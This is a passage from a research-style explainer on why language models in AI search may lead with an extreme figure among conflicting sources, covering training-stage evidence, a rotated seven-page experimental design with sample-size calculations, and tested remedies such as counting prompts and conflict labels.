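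*Planted in Pretraining, Swayed by Finetuning* tried to separate the effects of pretraining and finetuning by swapping finetuning data between models. It finetuned two base models, OLMo-7B and T5-11B, on each of two sets of example responses, one usually associated with OLMo and the other with T5. The researchers repeated this with three random seeds and measured 32 cognitive biases, including anchoring. Biases should be similar in models with the same base if they come from pretraining, and in models trained on the same examples if they come from finetuning.

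Models with the same base resembled each other more than models that shared examples. The researchers scored each way of grouping the models on a scale where 1 means tight, separate groups and 0 means overlapping groups. Grouping by base model scored 0.104, grouping by examples 0.028, and random grouping 0.014. Grouping by base model clearly fit best, but 0.104 is still close to 0, so models with the same base also differed a good deal. The two base models also differ in design, which could explain some of the apparent effect of pretraining text. A similar comparison of Llama 2 and Mistral models gave the same ordering.

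Judging by the individual scores, later training plays a larger role than that result suggests. On a scale from −1 to 1, T5's tendency to accept an argument because its conclusion was believable rose from −0.03 in the base model to 0.50 after training on examples. OLMo's fell from 0.04 to −0.32. Both base models thus showed little bias, and training on examples produced the bias in T5 and the opposite bias in OLMo. Most of the retrained models kept the direction typical of their base even when they learned from the other model's examples. Pretraining may therefore determine the direction of the bias and later training its strength. The experiment didn't include preference training, so it can't show whether raters' choices could override the base model's tendency.

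The evidence that later training causes a bias is strongest for overconfidence. *Large Language Models Are Overconfident in Their Own Responses* (2026) found that finished models' stated confidence was a worse guide to their accuracy than that of their base versions, whether or not the prompt used a chat format. *When Linguistic and Internal Confidence Diverge in Large Language Models* (2026) found that finished models generally expressed more confidence than base models. Their stated confidence had almost no correlation with the probability they gave their answers internally (−0.005), while the correlation in base models was weak (0.26). This is consistent with the reward models' lower scores for hedged answers, but finished models have usually been trained on both examples and preferences, and either could be responsible.

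The evidence on position is thinner. In *Lost in the Middle*, a base model and its instruction-tuned version both found facts in the middle of the input less reliably than facts at the start or end, which suggests that this difficulty begins in pretraining. The test didn't involve conflicting pages, so it can't show when models start to favour whichever page comes first.

The missing experiment would test one model on the same seven late-order pages after pretraining, after training on examples and after preference training. Base models don't reliably follow instructions, so the researcher would need to compare the probabilities the model assigns to "15" and "47" as the next word instead of asking for a summary. This is possible with open models such as Tulu, whose developers publish versions from several stages. The companies behind the main AI search products don't release their base models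 or preference data, so outsiders can test whether those products favour the 47 but not which stage of training caused it.

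## How to test a model for the bias and reduce it

A model may favour a page that reports 47 per cent because the figure is extreme, or because the page is the best written, the first in the list or from a famous institute. The experiment below separates these explanations by giving a model seven pages for each question and independently varying which figure, position and source name each page has. Nobody seems to have run this experiment, but most of its parts come from existing studies of source names and document order.

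### Rotating the figures, positions and names

The text of each page should make sense with any of the seven figures, so it can't include phrases like "nearly half". The pages should also describe equally good methods, because Pradhan and Goley found that describing a method can give an outlier much more influence. The source's name should appear only in the web address. Song and colleagues did this in their swap experiment by replacing every name in the text with "the website".

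Trying every combination of rotations would take 343 prompts per question (7 × 7 × 7). Seven are enough if the figures, positions and names rotate at different speeds. Number the texts, figures, positions and names from 0 to 6, with position 0 at the top of the list. In prompt r, which also runs from 0 to 6, text t gets:

figure t + r, position t + 2r, name t + 3r

If a result is above 6, subtract 7 until it isn't. The table follows the 47, here figure 0, through the seven prompts.

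| Prompt | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Text that contains the 47 | 0 | 6 | 5 | 4 | 3 | 2 | 1 |
| Its position | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 |
| Its source name | 0 | 2 | 4 | 6 | 1 | 3 | 5 |

Across the seven prompts, each figure, including the 47, appears once in each text, once at each position and once under each name. A model that always repeats the figure on the first page, in the same text or under the same name would therefore lead with the 47 in exactly one prompt.

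A weakness of this scheme is that the figures always follow each other in the same cycle. If 22 comes just before 47 in almost every prompt, 47 may look less extreme than it would after 9. The researcher should therefore number the figures in a new random order for each question. This also evens out, across questions, any odd results from models that weigh text, position and name together.

The model should also answer each question once without any pages. If it already answers that about half of orders arrive late, it may choose the 47 because the figure matches what it learned in training.

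### What to record

The main result is the first estimate the answer gives. Models round numbers, so the researcher needs a rule for matching an answer to a page. *SimpleQA Verified* (2025), a benchmark of factual questions, counts numerical sources as agreeing if they are within 5 per cent of the answer key. With that margin, an answer of 14.5 would match both the 14 and the 15 in the late orders example, so the test figures should be at least 11 per cent apart.

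The next measure is the leading figure's signed distance from the pool median, in median absolute deviations. For the late orders, 47 scores +10.7 and 9 scores −2. An unbiased model that led with each of the seven figures equally often would average +1.5 rather than zero, because 47 is so far above the rest.

The researcher should also note whether the answer gives a range and, if so, how many of the seven estimates fall within it. "Up to 47 per cent" doesn't count as a range, since it gives only an upper limit.

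A model that often leads with the 47 might favour large numbers, unusual numbers or bad news. A second set of questions, in which the outlier is the lowest figure, would separate a preference for large numbers from one for unusual numbers. Asking about on-time deliveries instead of late ones would help to separate both from a preference for bad news.

### How many questions it takes

If each source were equally likely to lead, the highest figure would lead 14.3 per cent of the time. Suppose the true rate for some model is 20 per cent. The number of questions needed to detect the difference is:

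n = [1.96 × √(p₀(1 − p₀)) + 0.84 × √(p₁(1 − p₁))]² ÷ (p₁ − p₀)²

Here p₀ is 0.143 and p₁ is 0.20. The 1.96 sets the risk of a false alarm at 5 per cent, and the 0.84 gives the test an 80 per cent chance of detecting a real difference of this size. The test therefore needs about 320 questions. The highest figure would lead in about 46 of them by chance, and in 64 with the biased model. Smaller biases take many more questions to detect.

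| How often the highest figure really leads | Questions needed |
|---|---|
| 17% | about 1,360 |
| 20% | about 320 |
| 25% | about 96 |
| 30% | about 47 |

Only answers that lead with a single source's figure count towards these totals. If 40 per cent of answers open with a range or an average instead, the researcher needs about 530 questions to get 320 usable answers.

Asking 16 questions 20 times each also produces 320 answers, but it isn't nearly as informative. If the model leads with the 47 once because of something peculiar to the late orders question, it will probably do so again, and the repeats say little about other questions. A standard formula estimates how many independent answers the repeats are worth:

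effective number = total answers ÷ [1 + (m − 1) × ρ]

Here m is the number of runs per question, and ρ measures how similar the answers to one question are, from 0 (no more alike than answers to different questions) to 1 (identical). With 20 runs per question and a ρ of 0.5, the 320 answers give about as much information as 30 independent ones.

The seven rotated prompts for a question are not independent either, so the researcher should work out how often the highest figure led within each question and then average across questions. The researcher could also get a margin of error with the method Song and colleagues used. They drew random samples of whole requests, keeping all the comparisons from a request together, and recalculated their scores 10,000 times.

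A few identical reruns are still useful, because they show how much the answers change even when the prompt doesn't. In *Do We Need an LLM to Know Why Sources Conflict?*, Khatri, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) asked models to classify disagreements between search results. Shuffling the results changed Gemini 3.8 Flash's classification for 9.4 per cent of questions, while repeating the same prompt changed it for 3.4 per cent.

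### Live search and earlier versions of the model

With fixed pages, the researcher knows what the model was given. The experiment should then move to live search, where the search itself can add bias and the researcher can't rotate the figures. The researcher would extract the figures from every page returned and compare their median with the figure that leads the answer. Saving those pages and giving them to the model again in rotated order would show how much of any difference comes from the model.

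This works best with an agent whose software logs everything it retrieves. In the responses that Mehri and colleagues collected through the programming interfaces of Perplexity and Gemini, every page listed as a search result was also cited, so the lists can't be used to tell which pages the model read and ignored. Correcting by selection probabilities also requires logs.

Live results vary from run to run, so the researcher should ask each question at least twice on each day of testing. Mehri and colleagues prove that a researcher who collects only one answer a day can't distinguish random variation from daily changes in the set of sources, however many days the test lasts. In their ChatGPT data, the sites cited in two answers overlapped by 30 per cent within the same session and 28 per cent across days, so nearly all the variation was random. Mehri and colleagues sell this kind of measurement,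 but their proof doesn't depend on their data.

The margin of error also needs to account for differences between days, as it does for differences between questions, because a software update can affect every answer on a given day. In a simulation by Mehri and colleagues, margins that ignored differences between days were supposed to contain the true value 95 per cent of the time. They contained it 76 per cent of the time with 25 questions and only 16 per cent with 1,600, because adding questions made the margins narrower.

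To learn which stage of training affects the bias, the researcher would run the fixed-page version on a base model and on its later versions. Every version should complete the same unfinished sentence, such as "The share of online orders that arrive late is about", so that the probabilities of the seven figures are comparable. Detecting a rise from 14.3 to 20 per cent between two versions takes about 680 questions per version if they answer different questions, and fewer if they answer the same questions and tend to choose the same figures.

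### Supplying missing information

No published study seems to have tested a remedy on several competing figures. Studies have tested the remedies below on shops, opinions and contested claims, with mixed results, so each would need its own test on numbers.

When the page gave no price, some models chose a familiar shop because they assumed it was cheap. Song and colleagues tested three ways of dealing with this. In each trial, a model chose between two equally suitable products, one from a shop it preferred and one from a shop it avoided. The researchers added the same price to both pages, stated in the prompt that the web address "has no relation whatsoever to the product's price", or stated in the prompt that the avoided shop was usually cheap. The table shows the percentage of trials in which each model chose the preferred shop.

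| Model | No remedy | Same price | "No relation" | "Usually cheap" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4-nano | 68.8 | 64.9 | 67.7 | 51.7 |
| Llama-4-Maverick | 95.7 | 88.6 | 96.7 | 83.2 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 83.9 | 66.2 | 83.3 | 76.5 |
| Qwen3.5-27B | 96.4 | 93.6 | 97.7 | 73.9 |
| Tulu-3-8B | 87.6 | 59.3 | 87.5 | 75.8 |

Adding the price reduced the bias in every model, but Qwen still chose the preferred shop almost 94 per cent of the time. Telling the models to ignore the shop had almost no effect. Telling them that the other shop was cheap lowered the rate by 7 to 23 percentage points, but this replaces one assumption with another that may be false. The developer also has to know in advance which shop the model avoids.

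For the late orders, the missing information would be the sample, the dates and the definition of "late". If the 47 covers only one city in the week before Christmas, that is a good reason not to lead with it. Opening the full page instead of relying on the snippet might be enough to supply these details, though the model would have more text to process. Adding them could make the bias worse if only the extreme figure comes with an explanation of how it was measured.

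A prompt might counter a model's assumptions about numbers with a warning that very high estimates are usually wrong. The warning would probably lower the figure the summary leads with, but it would do so even when the high estimate was the best one.

### Rebalancing the training pairs

Developers can also change the data used in preference training. When Song and colleagues trained models on pairs in which Amazon had the better product exactly half the time, the models' existing preference for Amazon almost disappeared. The 5,000 training pairs came from only 835 shopping requests.

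That is a modest amount of data, but the method corrected a preference between only two shops at a time. It also requires access to the model's weights, so a company that rents a model through a programming interface may not be able to use the method.

The equivalent for numbers would be pairs in which the better answer contains the more extreme figure half the time. Raters would have to judge the answers on something else, such as how well each describes the evidence. This might stop a model from treating a dramatic number as a sign of quality, but it wouldn't teach the model to prefer the median. It would learn that only if the better answer were the one with the representative figure whenever the studies were equally good.

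### Asking the model to count

People often reason better about "15 out of 100 orders" than about a probability of 0.15, because the count makes clear what the number refers to. *REFER* (Huang, Fayek and Zhang, 2025) tests whether counting also helps models summarise opinions fairly. The prompt tells the model to count the positive and negative reviews first, and then to write a summary that reflects those numbers.

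They tested five models on 900 sets of eight product reviews and 900 sets of 30 political tweets. A third of the sets were evenly split, and the rest had a three-to-one majority on one side or the other. One of their measures compares the mix of opinions in the summary with the mix in the sources, and a lower score means a fairer summary. The table shows the scores for prompts that asked the model to think step by step, and how much they changed when the prompt also asked for counts.

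| Model | Reviews | Change | Tweets | Change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5-Turbo | 34.8 | −4.1 | 36.2 | +0.5 |
| GPT-4o-mini | 30.2 | −4.3 | 32.6 | −2.5 |
| GPT-4o | 28.2 | −0.2 | 35.0 | −0.8 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 25.5 | +4.4 | 37.2 | +0.7 |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 27.0 | +1.0 | 38.4 | −5.3 |

The prompt helped in six of the ten cases, and the largest improvements were about 14 per cent. (The paper's caption describes the plus signs as improvements, but its text makes sense only if lower scores are better.) The smallest model got worse on both tasks. In one example, it summarised without counting, while the 70-billion-parameter model counted first as instructed.

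The fairest summaries came from a prompt that gave the model the true counts, which suggests that a program should do the counting where possible. For the late orders, a program could extract the seven figures, remove copies of the same study, calculate the median and range, and put them in the prompt. Both the program and a prompt such as "list every estimate before you answer" would cost little to run, but no published study has tested either on competing figures. The models that Huang and colleagues tested are now old, and newer ones may follow a counting instruction more reliably.

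### Telling the model why its sources disagree

Seven estimates may differ because the sources define "late" differently, some are out of date, or one is wrong. Each case calls for a different answer. Cattan and colleagues built a benchmark of 458 searches, which experts labelled with one of five situations: no conflict, answers that can all be correct, conflicting opinions or research, outdated information, and misinformation. They tested whether a model handles the conflict better when the prompt includes the label.

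Khatri and colleagues repeated the test on 406 of the searches. The table shows the percentage of answers that the language models grading them judged to have handled the conflict as the label requires.

| Label in the prompt | Cattan and colleagues | Repeat, graded by Gemini 2.5 Flash | Repeat, graded by Gemini 3.8 Flash |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 65.7 | 87.9 | 91.1 |
| Predicted by a model | 75.1 | 91.6 | 89.7 |
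| Correct label | 88.0 | 95.3 | 96.8 |

Correct labels improved results in every case. Predicted labels, the only kind a live system has, improved results by 9.4 points in the original study and by 3.7 points with one grader in the repeat. With the other grader, they made no significant difference. The graders in the repeat didn't see the sources, so they could judge whether an answer acknowledged a conflict but not whether it described the conflict correctly.

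Predicting the labels is cheap. Gemini 2.5 Flash cost $1.66 per thousand searches and chose the right label 61 per cent of the time. Specialised classifiers choosing from a fixed list cost at most $0.41, took less than a second, and were right 50 to 67 per cent of the time.

None of the five labels means "one figure is much higher than the rest", but one experiment tested something similar. Khatri and colleagues took 96 searches whose sources agreed and changed one source in each to give a plausible wrong answer. Gemini 3.8 Flash labelled 52 per cent of the altered sets as misinformation, so it missed about half of them. It gave the same label to 3 per cent of the originals. A source that disagrees with the rest may be right, so even with a perfect detector, the model should check the 47 rather than simply drop it.

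### Scoring how an answer reports conflict

An answer can also hide a disagreement that the model has seen. Liu, Halfaker and colleagues (2026), in *ConflictScore*, measure this by splitting an answer into separate claims and checking each claim against every source. They calculate two scores, both of which are better when lower:

conflict count = claims that some sources support and others contradict ÷ all claims

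conflict ratio = average over all claims of [contradicting sources ÷ (supporting + contradicting sources)]

If one page supports the claim that 47 per cent of orders arrive late and six contradict it, the claim scores 6/7, or 0.86. A claim of 15 per cent gets the same score if the checker requires an exact match. "Most estimates are between 9 and 22 per cent" should score 0, since six pages support it and the seventh page's 47 per cent is compatible with "most". A good range therefore gets a lower, better score, but a typical figure can score the same as an extreme one, so the experiment also needs to measure the distance from the median.

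Liu and colleagues used the scores to test prompts that ask for balance. Three models wrote 100 reports each from web pages that disagreed. A short instruction to be cautious and acknowledge conflicts lowered the conflict count only slightly, for example from 0.513 to 0.504 for GPT-5.4-Mini. More detailed rules gave similar results for two models, but Qwen3-32B did worse with them than with no instruction (0.558 against 0.539).

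The scores may understate how well the prompts worked. The sentence "A found 15 per cent, but B found 47" shows the disagreement, but if the software splits it into two claims, each one looks one-sided.

Showing a model where its answer conflicts with the sources worked better. Liu and colleagues had four models answer multiple-choice questions about common misconceptions, using ten pages from Google. The models then checked their answers against the pages and answered again. Accuracy rose by 1.0 to 4.1 points, and was 0.8 to 2.2 points higher than with a prompt that only asked the models to pay attention to the evidence. Where the check found a conflict, Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite corrected 37 of its 50 wrong answers and changed 5 of its 171 right answers to wrong ones.

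The method can turn a correct answer into a wrong one. In one example, a model correctly answered that chewing gum is legal in Singapore, then changed its answer because several official-looking pages said otherwise. Thirty copies of a press release could mislead a model about the late orders in the same way. The method also treats all sources as equally reliable.

Checking every claim against every source also takes a long time, because an answer with ten claims and 26 sources needs 260 checks. Running the checker on 2,293 test items, mostly single claims, took about six hours. For a question about one number, a developer could check only the leading figure, with one check per source.

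### Side effects

A remedy can reduce one bias and worsen another. Alessa and colleagues tried 18 remedies on summaries by older models. One summarised the beginning, middle and end of a review separately and gave each part equal space. With Llama-3-8B, this improved coverage of the whole review (average similarity rose from 0.843 to 0.910), but it also raised the share of summaries that leaned towards the beginning from 7.0 to 15.1 per cent. A prompt telling the model to be unbiased and leave nothing out raised that share to 22.9 per cent.

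A developer who tries a remedy on the seven-page experiment should therefore check position and source names as well as the leading figure. The test also needs some questions where the extreme figure is the right one to report. For example, one page could give 47 per cent, based on the tracking records of every parcel in the country, while the other six report small surveys. A model that answers "about 15 per cent" to those questions has only learned to avoid outliers.
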